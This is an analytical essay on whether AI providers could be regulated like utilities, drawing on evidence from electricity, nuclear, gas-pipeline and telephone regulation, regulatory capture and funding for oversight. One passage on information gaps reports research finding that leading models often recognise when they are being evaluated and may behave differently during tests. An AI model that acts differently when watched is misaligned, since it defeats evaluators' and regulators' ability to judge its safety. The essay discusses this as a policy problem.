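Weisman also argued that a company may maintain the quality of its regulated service if it sells related products in competitive markets. A telephone company known for bad lines, for example, may find it harder to sell other services to the same customers. An AI provider with a regulated model might similarly want to protect its reputation if it also sold office software. But this incentive would protect only the kinds of quality that customers could see.

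### Service that customers notice

Power cuts are easy to count, and regulators generally track them with two yearly averages: SAIDI, the minutes without power per customer, and SAIFI, the number of interruptions per customer. If 200,000 of a company's million customers lose power once in a year, for 90 minutes, its SAIDI is 18 minutes and its SAIFI is 0.2.

In a 2010 study of American electricity companies in the 1990s, Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka found that power cuts lasted longer under price caps and similar schemes, but were not clearly more frequent. Companies did not show the same deterioration where regulators also set service standards. One plausible reason that power cuts became longer but not clearly more frequent is that a company can save money immediately by employing fewer repair crews, which slows each repair while the lines fail about as often as before.

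Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, studied 143 electricity distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2003 to 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives to reduce the length and number of power cuts, the average time each customer spent without power per year fell by 40 per cent and the number of interruptions fell by 45 per cent.

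Some of that improvement may have come from new equipment that the companies would have bought anyway. The results also don't compare sheltered companies with exposed ones, because distribution companies usually have a local monopoly whether or not their regulator rewards quality. They do suggest that a monopoly will improve its service if the regulator can measure the improvement and pay for it.

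Experience in Ontario points the other way. *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009), an article in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, reports that electricity became less reliable over ten years of incentive regulation. Storms or ageing lines could also have caused a decline in one province, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of many companies.

A 2004 study of American telephone companies by Chunrong Ai, Salvador Martinez and David Sappington found that some measures of service were better under incentive regulation than under rate-of-return regulation, and others were worse. Telephone companies were replacing their old exchanges with digital ones at the time, which could reduce both costs and faults. Some also faced new competitors, and Brown and Sappington (2023) note in a paper on electricity regulation that competition can force a company to improve its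 service as well as lower its prices.

Some of an AI provider's oversight work affects things customers notice, such as whether the model is available and gives correct answers, and a commission could measure both. A provider under a price cap might therefore keep its model running reliably while cutting its search for dangerous abilities, which customers rarely see. A standard for reliability alone could make this worse by giving the company a reason to move staff from that search to reliability work.

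### Work that keeps a plant running

The best comparison of sheltered and exposed companies comes from American nuclear power. Regulated utilities originally owned all of the country's commercial reactors. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell their power at market prices. The rest stayed under price regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept overseeing safety at both groups of reactors.

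*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent increase in nuclear reactors' operating performance. The reactors' new owners achieved this mainly by shortening outages, the periods when a reactor is shut down for refuelling or repairs. Davis and Wolfram valued the additional electricity at $2.5 billion a year. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated the finding that reactors produced more after their sale.

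The owners had good reason to keep the reactors running. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker 2011), a summary of Davis and Wolfram's research, puts the profit from each additional hour of operation at about $120,000 for a typical plant, so a two-week shutdown would cost the owner about $40 million. A shutdown did much less damage to a regulated utility's profit, because the utility could usually replace the lost power from its other plants and recover the cost from customers.

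Competition may not explain the whole improvement. Ownership also became more concentrated as the reactors changed hands, and by the time of the study the three largest companies controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company that runs many reactors can learn from each of them and move experienced staff where they are needed. Such a company might have shortened outages under regulated prices too.

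Critics had worried that the new owners would neglect safety, since a company trying to shorten its outages might rush an inspection or put off a repair. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the sold reactors with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if accidents had fallen from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer accidents a year, because the sold reactors would probably have had two fewer anyway.

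Hausman's measures of safety included fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' exposure to radiation, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. After the sales, all of these fell at the sold reactors relative to those that remained regulated. The improvement is more notable because the sold reactors ran for more hours, which gave them more opportunities for an accident.

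Hausman's explanation is that better maintenance could improve both safety and profit. A malfunction can force a reactor to shut down for a long time, and the owner then loses sales and has to pay for the repair. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, she added that this depends on a safety regulator strong enough to close a dangerous plant. An owner might also skip repairs if it expected to close the plant soon, since it would have few future sales to protect.

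The safety improvement may have been much smaller than Hausman estimated. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the evidence on initiating events. After they corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, the estimated effect of a sale was much smaller. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008. Hausman responded to the issues they raised in a 2019 comment in the same journal.

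An estimate that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that competition makes reactors safer. But Lei and Tsai did not find that the sales made reactors more dangerous, and they criticized the result for initiating events, not those for fires or radiation exposure. Both analyses give little support to the critics' fear that owners exposed to competition would cut safety, but neither could measure the risk of a catastrophe, which matters most. Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer small accidents were also less likely to have a very large one.

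Scrutiny may have done more for safety than protection from competition. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American reactor licensing, found that reactors with longer reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other differences between them. Those reactors may also have differed in some way the study missed, such as having more cautious managers. If the reviews themselves helped, scrutiny can improve safety regardless of how a company sets its prices.

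AI oversight resembles reactor maintenance when a fault would interrupt the service. A provider that sells $50 million of access a day would lose $700 million in sales if an intruder forced it to shut down for two weeks, so it has a reason to pay for security even if it has rivals. But a dangerous AI model can help someone plan an attack while it continues to serve every other customer and earn money for the provider.

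A regulator could change this by ordering unsafe models out of service, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can with reactors. A provider with competitors would lose sales while the order lasted, and perhaps some customers permanently. A sheltered provider would have less to fear, particularly if its commission let it recover the lost revenue through higher prices later. The threat would also work only if the regulator could recognise a dangerous model, and nobody has shown that AI regulators can do this as reliably as nuclear inspectors can find a faulty pump.

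### Research with distant benefits

The evidence on research is more favourable to sheltering utilities from competition. Paroma Sanyal and Linda Cohen found in a 2009 study that American electric utilities reduced their research spending as states moved towards competition. Research often takes years to produce anything useful, and other companies may benefit as much as the one that paid for it. A regulated utility could recover the cost from its customers in the meantime, whereas a company facing competition had to find the money itself.

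Companies exposed to competition still invested. In research co-written by Kleit, owners of deregulated reactors were more likely than regulated utilities to invest in uprates, which let a reactor produce more than its original limit and can in some cases add as much as 20 per cent. An uprate gives the owner more electricity to sell as soon as the work is finished. Competition seems to have favoured investments like this over research that might help the whole industry many years later.

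Spending is only a rough guide to the value of research. A regulated utility might fund projects of little value because its customers bear the cost, and a fall in spending could come partly from cutting those projects.

Long-range AI safety research has much in common with utility research. Work on how a model reaches its answers, or on controlling systems more capable than any yet built, may not help a company's next product. Competitors can use the published results without paying for them. Shelter from competition could therefore help a provider fund this work, if its commission approved the expense.

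The decline in utility research is weak evidence about whether a company under competition would cut its everyday testing of models. An evaluator who examines a new model before release produces results within weeks, and those results are mainly useful for deciding whether to release, change or withdraw that model. Studies of staffing may be more relevant. Duff (2019) cites research that found labour and other non-fuel costs at power plants were lower after deregulation. Those savings may have come from better management, but a company that reduces its staff could also dismiss the people who look for faults.

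### Whether a sheltered company will stop

Oversight sometimes requires a company to shut down something that still makes money, and recent evidence suggests that regulated companies are reluctant to do this. *Does Regulation Distort Exit Decisions?* (Davis and Weber, 2025) examined American power plants from 2010 to 2023, when companies closed more than 130 gigawatts of coal capacity and more than 50 gigawatts of gas. Generating units under price regulation were 45 per cent less likely to close than unregulated ones.

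An unregulated owner closes a plant when it no longer expects sales to cover the cost of keeping it open. A regulated owner can recover that cost from customers and may keep earning a return on the capital invested in the plant. Davis and Weber conclude that some regulated owners have a strong incentive to keep capital-intensive equipment running. They studied plants that had become uneconomic, not dangerous, and a safety regulator's order to close a plant would override the incentive.

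The same incentive could affect an AI provider whose evaluators wanted to withdraw a model. Suppose the provider had spent $10 billion on a model the commission expected to last five years. After one year, $8 billion would still be in the rate base. If the allowed return were two percentage points above the cost of capital, keeping the model in service for another year would earn shareholders $160 million more than that cost. Withdrawing it could cost them the $8 billion if the commission decided the model was no longer used and useful.

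Letting the provider recover the $8 billion without a return, as Pennsylvania once did for some cancelled plants, would make the evaluators' advice less costly to follow. But the provider would also have less reason to find the danger before release, because customers would pay for the model either way.

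## How does utility regulation fail?

Regulated companies have cut safety work while earning more than their allowed return, bribed politicians, charged customers for reactors that never ran, and cited safety to keep out competitors. An AI provider with a regulated monopoly could be tempted to do any of these things.

### Safety money at PG&E

On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst under a neighbourhood in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Federal investigators blamed a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956 and an inspection programme that failed to find it, according to the *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013), which the California Public Utilities Commission's safety staff wrote for the case against the company.

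PG&E's customers had been paying for pipeline maintenance in their ordinary gas prices. Overland Consulting, an auditor working for the commission, compared what those prices had allowed PG&E to spend on its main gas pipelines and storage from 1997 to 2010 with what the company actually spent. PG&E hired an expert to do the same. The judge in the case, Wetzell (2015), in *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Alleged Violations by Pacific Gas and Electric*, set out both results:

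| Spending, 1997–2010 | Authorised | Spent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, commission's auditor | $1.021bn | $981m | $40m under |
| Capital projects, commission's auditor | $1.733bn | $1.616bn | $117m under |
| Operations and maintenance, PG&E's expert | $1.058bn | $1.101bn | $43m over |
| Capital projects, PG&E's expert | $1.355bn | $1.617bn | $262m over |

The two sides agreed almost exactly on how much PG&E had spent on capital projects, but their figures for how much the commission had authorised were $378 million apart. In every year but one, the commission had approved a settlement between PG&E and the other parties without specifying how much was for maintenance and how much for new pipe, so the experts had to infer those amounts from the totals. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a summary by a consultancy that testified in the case,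 maintains that PG&E spent at least what it was authorised to and that the audit was deficient.

Wetzell could not tell which side was right, except for 2004, when the commission had decided the amounts itself after a contested case. According to the commission's staff, both experts largely agreed that PG&E had underspent by about $70 million that year. But nobody could say how much of the shortfall was safety work, because PG&E's accounts did not separate safety work from other spending.

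Wetzell concluded from PG&E's own documents that the company had made unsafe budget cuts from the start of 2008 until the explosion. PG&E's engineers wanted to inspect its higher-stress pipelines with a device that travels through the pipe, but a 2008 review called this "not financially viable at current funding rates". The company inspected an average of 125 miles a year this way from 2005 to 2008, and 26 miles a year in 2009 and 2010. It relied more on a cheaper method, identifying and digging up places where the pipe may have corroded, which is poorly suited to finding a bad weld. According to the staff's brief, PG&E agreed that its gas transmission business had earned over $400 million more than its allowed return between 1997 and 2010.

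A later audit by Overland found that, in the decade before the explosion, PG&E failed to use $50 million meant for improving the smaller pipes that carry gas to homes (Insurance Journal, 2013). PG&E disputed some of the findings. Overland could not establish exactly where the money had gone, according to Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*.

In April 2015 the commission ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion, its largest penalty ever. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* lists $850 million for pipeline safety work, most of it on equipment that PG&E could not add to its rate base; a $300 million fine; a $400 million credit to customers; and about $50 million for other remedies. According to ABC30's *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion for deadly gas pipeline*, Michael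 Picker, the commission's president, doubted that penalties were enough, because PG&E had earned $1.6 billion in 2014 and was big enough to shrug them off.

The commission also began collecting more information about PG&E. Since 2011 it has required the company to report on gas transmission safety twice a year. In its report for the end of 2017, PG&E wrote that it had budgeted about $1.5 billion for gas transmission and storage that year and spent $1.2 billion, in line with what the commission had approved. The commission also told PG&E to assess risks across its whole system, and it hired an engineering firm, Cycla Corporation, to evaluate the company's next request for money for its local gas pipes.

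A one-way account would have prevented much of the argument, because the commission would have had to set the amount in advance. Instead, when the commission approved another PG&E settlement in 2004, it had warned that the company's freedom to decide how to spend the money did not permit it to defer maintenance.

But PG&E could have spent every authorised dollar and still run an unsafe pipeline. Its own expert testified that the amount in customers' prices and the amount the company should have spent were "two independent questions", and Wetzell agreed. An AI provider could similarly spend its whole oversight budget on tests that miss the most dangerous faults.

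Regulated monopoly did not make PG&E's failure inevitable. Southern California Gas was also a monopoly regulated by the same commission, yet in 2004 it planned to use the in-pipe device on about six times as many miles of pipe as PG&E did.

### What the company knows and the regulator doesn't

The commission audited PG&E's inspection programme in May 2010, four months before the explosion. The inspection team spent about two-thirds of its time for six months preparing for the audit, which Wetzell took as a sign of how much work the team had left undone. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigated the accident, later addressed two of its 29 safety recommendations to the commission.

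A regulator usually knows less than the company about what its work costs, and customers pay more as a result. David Baron and Roger Myerson analysed this problem in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982). Suppose it costs a monopoly AI provider either $4 or $6 to have a reviewer check a conversation, and only the provider knows which. The commission wants 10 million checks a year. An offer of $40 million won't cover the work if the true cost is $6, but an offer of $60 million leaves the provider with an extra $20 million if the true cost is $4.

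Baron and Myerson's answer is to make it less profitable to claim high costs. The commission could order only 6 million checks, for $36 million, from a provider that says each one costs $6. A provider whose true cost is $4 could then make $12 million by lying. The commission therefore has to pay it $52 million for 10 million checks, which leaves the same $12 million surplus if it tells the truth. In general,

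surplus = (high cost − low cost) × checks ordered from a high-cost provider

Customers save $8 million if checks are cheap, but get 4 million fewer checks if checks are expensive. The commission could eliminate the surplus only by ordering no checks from a high-cost provider. This trade-off is bad for oversight because the most capable models may also be the most expensive to check.

In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole assume the regulator can audit the company's costs afterwards. The audit shows how much the company spent, but not whether low costs came from luck or effort. They found that the regulator should let the company choose between a fixed payment, where it keeps whatever it saves, as under a price cap, and reimbursement of most of its costs. A company that expects low costs will choose the fixed payment. This gives it a strong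 reason to economise, but it still keeps some surplus.

In both models, the regulator can measure the service. In the example, glancing at a conversation and studying it for ten minutes would each count as one check, so a provider on a fixed payment would make the most money if its reviewers only glanced. Laffont and Tirole later found that hidden quality can be a reason to reimburse more of a company's costs, because a company that keeps its savings gains more by skimping on quality.

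The quality of a pipeline test is much easier to verify. An operator fills a section of pipe with water, raises the pressure above normal and sees whether the pipe holds. An inspector can watch and order a second test if the result is in doubt. PG&E tested only 14 miles of its existing pipeline this way from 2003 to 2010, and anyone with the records could have seen the shortfall.

An AI provider may not know how dangerous its own model is, so even an honest report to the commission could be wrong. Evaluators who find no dangerous abilities in a model may have missed one, and another team may find it a month later by phrasing a request differently. A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell the two apart.

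A regulator can learn more by running its own tests. It could also plant faults in a model without telling the reviewers and count how many they find. This would expose a reviewer who only glances at conversations, but the regulator would learn little about faults that nobody has thought of yet.

Regulators also learn by comparing companies, as the contrast between PG&E and Southern California Gas shows. Most American utilities have a monopoly in only one region, so a commission can look at how other utilities do the same work. If one company supplied all of the country's most capable AI models, its regulator would have no similar company to compare it with.

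### Capture and bribery

Even a well-informed regulator may favour the company it regulates. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company has a lot to gain from one favourable rule, so it hires lobbyists and contributes to campaigns. Each customer loses too little from the rule to bother fighting it. According to Stigler, the benefits industries seek from the state include subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, and help with fixing prices.

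FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, obtained a subsidy by bribery. One of its subsidiaries owned two nuclear plants that sold power in a competitive market, and the company said the plants could not survive without help. In 2019 Ohio's legislature passed House Bill 6, which was to give the plants about $150 million a year through a charge on electricity bills, capped at 85 cents a month for households. The law also subsidised two old coal plants and weakened the state's requirements for renewable energy and energy efficiency.

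FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had paid about $60 million to a political group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives, who used the money to gain power and pass the bill. FirstEnergy admitted its part in 2021 and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. A federal jury convicted Householder in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

The company also admitted paying $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chairman of the state's utility commission. Under him, the commission dropped a requirement that FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities file a rate case in 2024, which would have opened their profits to review. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died in 2024 before his trial. Ohio repealed the nuclear charge in 2021, before customers had paid it, but they kept paying for the coal plants until 2025.

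A utility can influence its regulator without bribery. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that two California commissioners recused themselves from the San Bruno penalty decision after e-mails emerged in which PG&E had asked for a different judge in a rate case.

Stigler's theory doesn't fit every case. Congress opened the American airline and trucking industries to competition around 1980, although most established companies wanted to keep the old rules. Bribery also happens without price regulation, since the nuclear plants in the FirstEnergy case already sold their power at market prices. But a company has something valuable to ask of a utility commission, which can add a small charge to millions of bills that customers have to pay.

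In 2026 several commentators accused AI companies of inviting regulation to secure their own position. A Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial, reprinted in the Times Leader, described the companies' support for a slowdown as "pulled from the old playbook of regulatory capture". It argued that industry-approved controls would keep today's leading companies on top, and compared those companies with NV Energy, which had fought to protect its electricity monopoly in Nevada. *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026) also warned that regulation could entrench the largest companies.

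*Of course the government should regulate AI*, a Los Angeles Times column, argues that AI companies want rules too weak to constrain them. It cites an accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board, but does not mention government oversight. The column also criticises OpenAI's proposal to make a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology the main AI regulator, because virtually every AI company belongs to a consortium that the institute runs.

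The companies give other reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that AI systems which build better versions of themselves "could outrun our ability to understand and control" them. He wants binding regulation like that for cars, aircraft and medicines, and thinks it could be too late if governments wait for harm to appear first, as they usually have. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favours lighter regulation. He has said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it.

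Even if these reasons are sincere, the rules may still help the companies that ask for them. AT&T also turned to state regulation to restrain its competitors, according to Gabel, and its customers did gain a connected network. The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of its effects than its supporters' motives are. For example, a $50 million safety test would be a minor expense for the largest AI providers but could keep a new company out of the market. A licensing system that limited the number of providers would keep that company out even if it passed the test.

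### Reactors that customers paid for

In 2008 South Carolina Electric & Gas and Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility, agreed to build two reactors at the V.C. Summer nuclear plant. A 2007 state law allowed South Carolina Electric & Gas to charge customers for the cost of financing the reactors during construction, and to recover what it had prudently spent even if it abandoned the project. Pennsylvania's used-and-useful law had left the risk of a cancelled reactor with Duquesne Light's shareholders, but South Carolina's law moved most of that risk to customers.

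The company raised its prices nine times to pay for the reactors, which eventually made up about 18 per cent of a typical household's bill. Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was leading their construction, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Four months later the owners abandoned the reactors, which had cost them about $9 billion and had never produced any electricity.

The law gave the company little reason to stop earlier. Customers were already paying a return on the money it had spent, so a delay that raised the cost of the project could also increase its profit. Bechtel, an engineering firm the owners had hired to review the project, warned that they would not finish the reactors on schedule, but South Carolina Electric & Gas hid the firm's findings from the regulators. Kevin Marsh, the chief executive of its parent company, later pleaded guilty to fraud and received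 a two-year prison sentence.

Customers had paid about $2 billion by the time construction ended. In 2018 the state commission approved a takeover by another utility, Dominion Energy, under which customers would pay roughly $2.3 billion more over 20 years.

Charging customers during construction does reduce how much the company has to borrow. It also shifts some of the risk away from investors, who might otherwise refuse to finance a ten-year project because they could lose everything if it fails. Georgia also let a utility charge customers in advance for two reactors of the same design at the Vogtle plant. Both were running by 2024, though seven years late and at more than twice the original cost.

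An AI provider would have a weaker case for charging in advance, because training a model takes months, not a decade. It might still need to recover the cost of a model it abandons for safety reasons. The commission could cap that cost before training begins and require evaluators to report directly to the commission. If the provider concealed a warning, its shareholders would have to bear everything it spent from then on.

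### Safety as an argument against rivals

AT&T defended its ban on other companies' equipment by arguing that such equipment could harm the telephone network. One of the banned devices was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not hear the conversation. It had no electrical connection to the network. The FCC nevertheless sided with AT&T in 1955, after agreeing that the device made the user's voice harder to understand at the other end.

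A federal appeals court overturned the decision the following year. It pointed out that customers could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The court said a customer was entitled to use a telephone in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

AT&T continued to oppose devices that did more. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The user placed a telephone handset in a cradle, which passed sound between the phone and the radio. In 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone did not harm the network and struck down AT&T's ban. Customers could then attach other companies' devices as long as the devices did not harm the network.

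AT&T then required customers who wired such equipment directly into the network to rent a protective device from the telephone company. The device protected the network, but it also made competitors' products more expensive, while AT&T's own telephones did not need one.

The danger was real. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1970 that badly made equipment could put dangerous voltages on the line, send signals that were too strong, unbalance the line's two wires, or confuse the switches with faulty control signals. Engineers could measure all four, and from 1975 the FCC drew up technical standards for them and a registration scheme. Once a manufacturer had its equipment tested and registered the results, customers could plug it in without a protective device. The telephone companies' equipment had to meet the same standards. The network kept working as competition in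 telephones grew.

A monopoly AI provider could use similar arguments against independent evaluators or companies whose software connects to its models. Some of its objections might be justified, because giving outsiders access to a model's parameters makes theft easier. Under the FCC's approach, someone other than the provider would define the danger and test for it, and the provider would be held to the same standard. This is harder for AI, because nobody has a short list of measurable harms like the four voltage and signal problems. Until such a list exists, the regulator would depend heavily on the provider's account of what is dangerous.

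### What accounts can correct

Better accounting would deal with several of these problems. A one-way account would stop a provider from keeping unspent oversight money. A limit on recoverable costs, set before a project begins, would stop the provider from charging customers more and more as the project fails. Accountants can also check whether the allowed return is higher than investors need.

A utility commission would need its own technical staff, access to the models and the authority to order further tests to judge whether $1 billion is enough for oversight, whether the evaluators are any good, whether a provider should abandon a model halfway through training, or whether a rival's product is as dangerous as the provider claims. Without them, it could approve an oversight budget and confirm that the provider had spent it, as California's commission could have done with PG&E, and still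 not know whether the work was safe.

Technical staff alone cannot prevent regulatory capture, especially if they hope to work for the provider later. Rules on outside payments and future employment would help, but a company and an official who both want to hide a bribe can keep it out of the accounts. In Ohio, it took a federal criminal investigation to expose the bribery scheme.

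## Who proposes treating AI providers as utilities?

Legal scholars, economists and a member of Congress have proposed applying utility law to AI. Most want to stop a few large companies from abusing their power over customers and competitors, and some also want safety standards or licensing. None appears to propose the whole arrangement, in which the law protects an AI provider from competition and a commission includes the cost of oversight in the provider's prices.

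Sam Altman of OpenAI used "utility" more loosely in March 2026, when he described "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Sitaraman quotes the remark and notes that the idea of AI as a public utility has become increasingly common. But Altman's comparison is about how companies might sell AI. Many already charge business customers for the amount of text their models process, much as electricity companies charge for each unit of power. Petrol stations also charge by the amount sold, without a commission setting their prices, so calling intelligence a utility in this sense does not commit OpenAI to regulated prices, open accounts or a duty to serve everyone.

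### Using utility law to open up the industry

Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, sees public utility law as a set of tools with several goals, such as reliable service, fair prices and access for everyone. He asks which parts of the AI industry need regulation and which tools suit each part. Of the traditional goals he lists, preventing "destructive competition" comes closest to the case for sheltering an AI provider from competition, since a race in which companies cut their safety tests would be destructive. However, he groups this goal with building infrastructure and keeping services running.

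Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, the application ChatGPT relied on the model GPT-4, which ran on Microsoft's cloud computers. Those computers used chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. They describe the chip layer as extremely concentrated and say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud. Models are expensive to train, and Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly. Many companies sell applications, but they all depend on a few suppliers.

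Narechania and Sitaraman worry that these suppliers will overcharge, favour their own products and gain too much political influence. They also suggest that weak competition may contribute to bias and poor privacy in AI. In Jensen and colleagues' model, by contrast, strong competition is the danger. Both could be right, because they concern different harms. A company may be careless with its customers' data if it has no rivals, and may rush a dangerous model to release if it has close ones.

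The main tools that Narechania and Sitaraman take from utility law are separation of business lines, equal access, price regulation and interoperability (making one company's systems work with another's). Equal access may not be enough by itself. For example, a cloud company that also sells its own AI model might charge a rival model company $100 for computing that costs $60 to provide. An equal-access rule would make it charge its own model division $100 too, but that money would stay within the company, and the rival would still pay $40 above cost. A regulator could cap the price at $65. It could also make the company sell one of the two businesses, so that the cloud provider no longer had its own model to favour, though it might still overcharge everybody.

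This kind of price regulation moves most of the $40 from the cloud company to its customers. To pay for oversight, a regulator would have to leave some of the $40 in the price and make the company spend it on evaluators.

An earlier draft of the article, Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), had a section on entry restrictions and licensing requirements, but the published version's list of tools includes neither. Restricting entry is the tool that would shelter an AI provider from rivals, so omitting it leaves the published version further from regulated monopoly, though the omission doesn't prove that Narechania and Sitaraman rejected the idea.

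They also reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, because the industry's basic structure is fairly stable even when its products are not. This argument is stronger for separating cloud companies from model companies, which a regulator can do without knowing their costs, than for setting prices. Setting a price requires knowing those costs, which can change quickly while the four layers stay the same.

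### The Vanderbilt papers

Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group that has applied these tools to particular layers and summarises its papers in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In *How to Regulate the Cloud* (September 2025), Asad Ramzanali describes a $600 billion market and proposes separating business lines, requiring interoperability and neutrality towards customers, and designating the cloud as critical infrastructure. In a talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali compares the cloud companies with railways. He says the states and Congress regulated railway prices when railways controlled 90 per cent of coal transport. For the cloud, however, he recommends interoperability, equal treatment and, if necessary, separation.

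*AI Neutrality* (January 2026), by Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan, covers the model layer. Many start-ups build their products on models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If one of those companies sells a product similar to a start-up's, it could give that start-up slower service or withhold its newest model. Ramzanali and Rajan recommend a rule like net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic alike.

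*After the AI Crash* (March 2026) considers what Congress could do if the trillions of dollars invested in AI end in a financial crash. It suggests turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud, separating parts of the industry and introducing utility-style regulation. The separation would be modelled on the Glass-Steagall Act, which once kept ordinary banking apart from investment banking.

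A crash could make it easier to fit oversight into regulated prices. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres and another company buys them for $30 billion after a crash. At an allowed return of 9 per cent, customers would pay a return of $9 billion a year if the commission used the original cost, but $2.7 billion if it used the sale price. The difference of $6.3 billion is more than six times the budget for human reviewers in the earlier example. A commission could therefore add the reviewers and still keep bills much lower than if it had used the original cost.

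The group's proposals also address more than market power. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) combines utility-style regulation of private companies with government-provided AI. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (December 2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart call for a new expert agency that would require safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. They think laws covering only a few frontier companies may be necessary now but would miss problems in surrounding markets, such as search engines and data brokers.

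Sitaraman and Ramzanali wrote or co-wrote so many of these works that the works represent one school of thought rather than separate endorsements.

Others would apply utility law to data or the cloud. Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?*, argues that the huge datasets held by the leading AI companies are becoming a kind of infrastructure and need attention as well as the models. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* describes utilities as "essentially legal monopolies" that provide crucial services under government oversight. The oversight argument depends on this form of utility, but the article applies it to the cloud. A regulated cloud company might notice that a customer was training an unusually large model, but the customer, which might have many competitors, would still be responsible for testing it.

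### What telephone history suggests

*Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* gives little support to a monopoly sheltered from competition. Lawrence, who wrote the essay in 2024 while he was policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that an industry with very high fixed costs can still have several competitors, as in the American mobile market, where three large companies each run a national network.

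Lawrence also thinks competition in telephone equipment led to more invention. In the five years after 1967, which included the FCC's *Carterfone* decision, the number of equipment companies nearly doubled. Bell's local companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 per cent in 1986, after the break-up. Research he cites found no fall in the number of high-quality patents from Bell Labs. For AI, he suggests that standard interfaces could protect competition among applications even if only a few companies can afford to train the models.

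Lawrence's evidence on security is more relevant to oversight. The three mobile companies together receive thousands of requests a day from law enforcement agencies for things like call records and phone locations, and have set up special centres to answer them. Smaller competitors get such requests too, and Congress has passed detailed laws about what the agencies may ask for. Lawrence concludes that a competitive industry can support a good security system if companies and governments both invest in it.

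This shows that companies will pay for a security task while competing, at least when the law requires it of all of them. But the task is much better defined than AI oversight. A request for call records specifies what the company must hand over, and the agency knows whether it has received them. Nobody can send an AI provider an equally precise request for every dangerous ability its model might have.

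### Standards for the leading models

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the AI policy economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) come closest to arguing for utility regulation as a way to pay for oversight. Foundation models are large models that companies can adapt to many uses. Vipra and Korinek would reserve utility-style regulation for the most capable ones because they expect plenty of competition among the rest. Even for those, they say only that it may become desirable if the models grow important enough to the economy.

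Vipra and Korinek see risks to safety from both competition and monopoly. Competitors may release models too quickly and spend too little on safety research, whereas a dominant company might take more account of the harm it could cause. But a dominant company could also gather scarce chips and skilled staff, develop dangerous abilities sooner and gain more influence over its regulator. They therefore want governments to hold the leading companies to high safety standards while keeping the market open to challengers. They say that regulators should not determine how many companies there are. A law that sheltered one AI provider from all others would determine that number.

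A company might need a licence, which could depend on its safety, prices and quality of service. The government could set minimum safety standards, audit the models or require outside audits, and make companies publish test results. It could also list harms for which a company would lose its licence.

Vipra and Korinek suggest that a regulator could cap a monopolist's prices or total revenue, based on its costs or its rate of return. They doubt that this would be easy, partly because of the familiar difficulties of finding out a company's costs and choosing the right return. They add that rapid innovation keeps changing the costs, and that political pressure for low prices can reduce investment or quality. As an alternative, they mention letting the company propose its own prices for the regulator to approve.

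Vipra and Korinek discuss price caps as a remedy for overcharging and safety as a standard that companies have to meet, but they don't connect the two. A regulator that based prices on cost would have to decide whether to count safety audits among the costs, and a utility commission might well do so.

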